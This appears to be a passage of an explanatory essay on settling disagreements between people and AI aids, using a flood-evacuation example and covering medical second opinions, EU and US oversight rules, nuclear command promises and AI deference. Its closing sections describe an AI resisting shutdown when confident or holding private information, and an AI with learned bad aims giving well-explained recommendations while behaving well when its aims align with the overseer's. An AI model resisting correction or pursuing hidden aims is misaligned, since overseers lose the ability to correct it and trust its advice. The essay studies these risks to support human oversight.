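Requiring the human and the AI to agree makes sense for a missile launch, because a launch on a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The rule also raises the chance of not responding to a real attack, and a government may fear that this would weaken deterrence. In the river town, the same rule would be dangerous, because people could drown if the manager blocked a necessary evacuation, while families can return home after a needless one. The town should let either the manager or the AI trigger the evacuation, or at least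 the early steps, such as opening the shelters and calling the bus drivers.

These figures hold only if the manager and the aid make their errors independently. If she reads the aid's answer first and tends to adopt it, the two will make more of the same errors, and the second judgement will add little protection. She can reduce this problem by recording her own probability and preferred action before she opens the aid. That takes a minute and gives the town a record of which was right when they disagreed, though she may then be inclined to defend her first answer.

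### Asking another person

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for medicine. The doctor in charge makes a diagnosis and an AI gives a second opinion. The doctor goes ahead if the AI agrees, and otherwise another human doctor gives an opinion. This saves doctors' time when the AI agrees, and it means that a person who can take responsibility helps settle the disagreements.

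With the manager's and the aid's accuracy figures, 26 cases in 100 would go to another person. In 72 of the other 74, both are right. In the remaining two, both are wrong, and on a yes-or-no question they give the same wrong answer, so under the rule no one reviews it. More errors would go unreviewed if the doctor had seen the AI's answer before making a diagnosis.

The other person also has to be good at disputed cases, which may be harder than average. The aid is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so always following it would settle 69 percent of them correctly. An adjudicator who settles 80 percent correctly raises overall accuracy from 90 to about 93 percent, while one who settles 60 percent correctly lowers it to about 88 percent. A respected expert could therefore make the results worse without anyone realising it.

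An adjudicator who doesn't know which answer came from the human and which from the AI can't decide out of loyalty to a colleague or faith in a machine. The senior consultant in Riyadh rated patients without seeing either earlier rating and agreed with the physician in 12 of the 20 disagreements. But a blinded adjudicator who has only the written file can't consider what the physician saw at the bedside. In the river town, a hydrologist on the phone would need to be told what the manager noticed on the levee, but not that it was her reason for rejecting the aid.

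In a later paper, *"I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor"*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel warn that a conflict with an AI can shift the burden of proof onto the doctor. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors for a short justification in a random sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the AI.

### Looking for the deciding fact

Often a dispute turns on one uncertain fact. Suppose the manager and the aid both think the chance of flooding is 50 percent if an upstream embankment has failed and 5 percent if it hasn't. The manager puts the chance of a failure at one in nine, because she thinks the dropping gauge means the flood is easing. The aid puts it at five in nine. Their overall estimates are:

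manager: 1/9 × 50% + 8/9 × 5% = 10%

aid: 5/9 × 50% + 4/9 × 5% = 30%

Suppose also that both count a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, so both favor evacuation when the probability is above 20 percent. The manager would wait, while the aid recommends evacuation. If a crew can drive to the embankment and report back in twenty minutes, both estimates will move to 50 percent or both to 5 percent, and either way they will agree on what to do.

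Another reading from the town's own gauge might be more precise, but it wouldn't settle the dispute if the manager and the aid both expect the same reading whether or not the embankment has failed. To find a useful observation, the manager can ask the aid which result would change its recommendation, then ask herself which would change her own conclusion. If nothing the crew could find would change either one, sending them would waste twenty minutes.

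This procedure is probably the best of the five when there is time for it, because it improves the decision instead of only determining who makes it. It can't resolve a dispute over whether to endanger nursing-home residents to protect everyone else. It also needs a fallback rule, because if the crew hasn't reported by 10:40, someone still has to decide before the road floods.

### How much weight does the other view deserve?

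Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Adam Elga argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give the peer's view as much weight as her own. Her confidence in her own answer is no reason to favour it, since the peer was just as likely to be right. Thomas Kelly and others reply that the evidence still matters, so if one peer has read it correctly, moving halfway towards the other's mistake makes her view less reasonable.

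The manager and the aid are not peers if the aid has a better record on cases like this one. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the belief of a genuine authority should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. The break-even condition gives this view some support, because a person who departs from a more accurate adviser whenever her own reasons seem strong will do worse than someone who always follows the adviser, unless more than half of those departures are correct.

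Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons can't recognise an outrageous answer. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose views are strong evidence. Her objection seems even stronger for an AI, because human experts rarely make an absurd mistake without some sign of confusion, whereas a model may describe a nonexistent second ambulance as fluently as a real one. Neither view establishes how good the aid is tonight, and if its record comes from ordinary evenings, the manager may not know whether it is her superior, her peer or neither.

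### Exchanging estimates until they agree

The manager and the aid could also take turns stating their probabilities, each revising after hearing the other's. Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two ideal reasoners with a common prior can very probably come within ε of each other after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits, however much evidence each has.

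*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the conditions of Aumann's theorem with a weaker condition that people and AI models might meet. In its protocol, the model first makes a prediction. The person either agrees or gives her own estimate, in which case the model revises its prediction, and they continue until their estimates are close. In another version, the person only names the action she prefers, and the model learns from that.

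Both sides' estimates must be calibrated, but neither side has to be an ideal Bayesian. Estimates are calibrated if events called 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. This must also hold given the other side's last answer. For example, on evenings when the manager has said 10 percent and the aid then says 30 percent, the water must come over about 30 percent of the time.

Under this condition, every large disagreement leads to an improvement. Let p be one side's estimate, q the other's calibrated reply, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then, on average:

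(p − y)² = (q − y)² + (p − q)²

Moving from the manager's probability p to the aid's calibrated probability q reduces the average squared error by the square of the gap between them. If p is 10 percent and q is 30 percent, the error falls by 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue forever.

The proof makes such a protocol attractive for a task like predicting hospital admissions, where thousands of outcomes show whether each side is calibrated. A town with one flood in ten years has too few outcomes to check this. People may also give in, which produces agreement without the improvement. The largest gains come when the two sides have different evidence to pool. If the manager and the aid have the same file, the exchange can correct errors of judgement, but it can't add a fact that neither has.

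In debate, a related method, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), human judges who could not read the underlying story were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested AI judges instead. When the judge and the debaters had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate may therefore help least in disagreements where the overseer already has all the evidence.

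### The right to override under European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar (activeMind.legal).

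These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI that sorts emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and a flood-evacuation aid might fall outside the high-risk list.

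Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects a human overseer's power to reject an AI's output but does not specify when to use it. A triage system could comply whether the nurse using it overrides it in every disagreement or never does. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control. In most other high-risk uses, the output can stand without confirmation unless someone objects.

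Article 14 also requires companies to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on the companies providing AI and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Being aware of the bias would not give an ambulance dispatcher with forty calls waiting more time to check each one. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that more capable AI will be harder to supervise because people trust it more.

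### US policy on autonomous weapons

US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if an operator supervises them.

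The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and as War on the Rocks points out, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, then have no part in selecting the particular target. A defence official described the directive as stricter than this, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that it keeps a human operator in the loop whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities.

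The directive sets no procedure for an officer who thinks a system has misidentified a target, beyond her general duty to follow the law and the rules of engagement. It does require a weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended to stop or request further input from an operator. The controls must also give operators a clear way to switch functions off.

It also covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to a chatbot like the one behind the false report on the Chinese ship. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should include software that chooses targets and directs forces. CSIS also urges the military to adopt autonomy faster, since people can't keep up with the data and the pace of future fighting.

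The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, but no new version appeared to be public by early December. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for the use of AI and requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct their results.

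A Senate committee proposed more detailed rules in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft would require ways for a person to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could include the successful overrides that are mostly missing from the public record. The draft would also forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version was less specific, and the draft's future in Congress was uncertain when Liang wrote.

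### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in some form, but North Korea and Israel have not. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares the wording. India says decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control", while the UK promises "human political control". Pakistan urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role, but opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them.

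Some promises of human control cover the advice behind a nuclear decision as well as the order. In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Pakistan endorsed the same wording in 2024, and the US government reaffirmed its own promise in May 2026. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, notes that the United States refers to human control for nuclear decisions but only to human judgement for conventional weapons.

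If an AI reports an incoming attack and the president thinks it is a false alarm, these promises allow the president to refuse to launch, as people hope a modern Petrov would. They also allow a frightened president who believes an attack is real to launch, even if the AI correctly says the alarm is false. A rule that either the president or the AI can block an irreversible act would protect against both errors, but none of the seven states has promised to give an AI a veto. They have a reason not to, because a faulty or hacked system could then prevent a response to a real attack.

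The promises also lack agreed definitions and any means of enforcement. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, leaders need to know when an AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time may be the hardest of these to guarantee, because a declaration cannot give a president longer to decide if missiles would land in eight minutes.

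### The case for human authority

A person can be held accountable for a decision. If the manager leaves the nursing home in danger, its residents' families can question her, sue the town or vote out the council that appointed her. They can't hold the aid accountable in any of these ways. The town can penalize the aid's supplier, but the supplier didn't decide how much danger the frail residents would face that night.

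Accountability can become unfair when a person has responsibility without power. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a valve was shut because an indicator light had gone out. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve.

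The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position. His employer, Skyguide, had tolerated the practice of leaving one person on duty at night, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning system and the main phone lines. In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. Blaming only the controller would have left in place the conditions that produced his mistake.

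Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and makes a broader criticism. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit this evidence to democratic review before using the system.

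Green's argument is strong against untested oversight, but it does not show that human authority is useless, since clinicians in some experiments did improve on the AI. His proposal would allow a hospital to rely on its doctors' overrides if it could show that enough of those overrides were right.

A second argument for human authority is legitimacy. The people of the river town have a say in who runs their emergency service, and may reject even a good decision by a system they never authorised. Supporters of AI authority can reply that the council could authorise the aid by a public vote, as it might approve an automatic floodgate. This reply seems right for a narrow, revocable power. It is less convincing for choices about whose lives to risk, because the vote would have to settle those choices in advance, and many residents would not foresee what they were approving.

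Authority may also be hard to take back from AI. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement by making difficult decisions, so officers who routinely defer to AI will not develop it. It recommends training officers to challenge AI advice and to work without it. Its claim that people in high-stakes settings accept automated advice 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when it is demonstrably wrong, is too general. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched to wrong advice they could check in only about 8 percent of cases. But the argument about skill doesn't depend on that figure, since even a manager who resists bad advice needs practice to know what to do instead.

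### The case for AI authority

If an AI is measurably better than people at a decision, a human veto also harms people. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 evacuations and the manager's overrides reduce that to 87. The people harmed by the three additional errors are no better off because a human made them. An AI can also answer in seconds and, if its designers have kept its noise low, give the same answer at any hour. The same reasoning supports the rule that pilots follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Few passengers would want their pilot to consult the controller instead.

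TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has one task, so engineers can measure its performance in millions of simulated encounters. A general LLM that advises on an evacuation has to combine a forecast, traffic, hospital capacity and a judgement about acceptable risk. Its accuracy on the forecast would justify giving it authority over the forecast, but not over the rest of the decision.

An AI's errors may also be more concentrated. A hundred managers in towns on different rivers make mostly separate mistakes, but if all the towns use the same model and it gets a new weather pattern wrong, they may all fail in the same week. Even if the AI made fewer errors on average, the worst week could be far worse, because neighbouring towns could no longer send help. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat raise a similar concern about armies that rely on common AI systems.

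AI leaders disagreed about who should have final authority in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. An AI used in a crisis can do both, because forecasting the river is a task, but deciding which residents should bear the risk is closer to governing.

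### When an AI should defer

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in 2017, examines the question from the machine's side. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Switching off has a value of 0. If the human always knows what is good for her, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The value of waiting is then the average of U with every negative result replaced by 0, which can't be lower than the value of either alternative:

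E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human who is always right is worth 7, because she prevents every bad result. If she is right only with probability h, whichever case is true, waiting is worth:

0.7 × h × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − h) × 10 = 10h − 3

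This is more than 4 only if h is above 70 percent. So with equal stakes on both sides, deferring is better when the human is more likely to be right than the robot. If the robot becomes 99 percent sure, the human has to be right more than 99 percent of the time for deferring to be better. The robot has a reason to defer only while it is uncertain and believes the human knows something useful about what it should do.

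That belief can be wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot may stop deferring if its designers made an error in how it represents human values. Its confidence could then come from the same error that the off-switch exists to correct.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) drops this assumption and finds that an AI with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown, even when it shares the goals of a perfectly rational human. For example, it may know that the human will stop a good action because she can't see why it is good. Letting the two exchange limited information can make the AI defer less. Giving both the same information therefore removes one reason for an AI to resist its overseer, but only partly narrowing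 the gap may not help.

### When the overseer cannot tell

Suppose the manager would send the buses over the hill, but the aid recommends the low road by the river, explaining that the rainfall pattern makes a landslide on the hill likely. The aid may have detected a danger that she doesn't know how to find in the same data. It may have misread the map. Or it may have learned an aim she doesn't share, for example because its training rewarded short recorded evacuation times, and the low road is faster. All three could produce the same recommendation with an equally good explanation.

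A decision-maker who disagrees with an AI aid can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is right. If the aid has better judgement than she does, she should expect it to recommend things that look wrong to her, and she loses the benefit of that judgement if she overrides them all. But if she accepts every recommendation that comes with a good explanation, she can't stop an AI that is mistaken or has bad aims.

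The stakes can justify an override even if the AI is usually right. Suppose that 90 percent of its surprising recommendations are better than the overseer's choice, 9 percent are honest errors and 1 percent come from bad aims. Following a better recommendation gains 1 unit, following an error loses 1, and following one with bad aims loses 200. The average result of following them all is:

0.90 × 1 − 0.09 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.19

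The overseer would do better to reject them all and get 0. If bad aims caused only 50 units of harm, the average would be +0.31 and she should follow the AI. The break-even point is 81 units. The argument for human authority based on flawed values is therefore strongest for decisions that could cause enormous and irreversible harm, and much weaker for minor decisions such as closing a car park.

In reality, nobody knows whether the 1 percent figure is right. A good record helps to rule out frequent errors, but it is weaker evidence against bad aims, because an AI with bad aims could still behave well whenever its aims and the overseer's call for the same action. The manager therefore needs other evidence, and could send a crew to look at the hillside or ask a geologist. Developers can also look inside the model for signs of its aims, but these methods are not yet reliable enough to be the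 main safeguard.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even over its other ethical judgements. This is because its training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it should not deceive people or sabotage their attempts to stop it. A sufficiently confident robot in the off-switch game stops deferring, whereas Claude is meant to accept correction even when it is confident, since a model with flawed values might be just as confident.

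Giving the person the final word leads to a worse outcome when the AI is right and the person is wrong. If the hillside collapses, the manager who overrode the aid will have sent the buses into the landslide, and the aid will have let her by accepting her decision. Anthropic thinks this risk is worth accepting while nobody can reliably verify an AI's values. That reason for deferring to the person becomes weaker as the harm a wrong decision could do gets smaller and the AI's advice gets easier to check.
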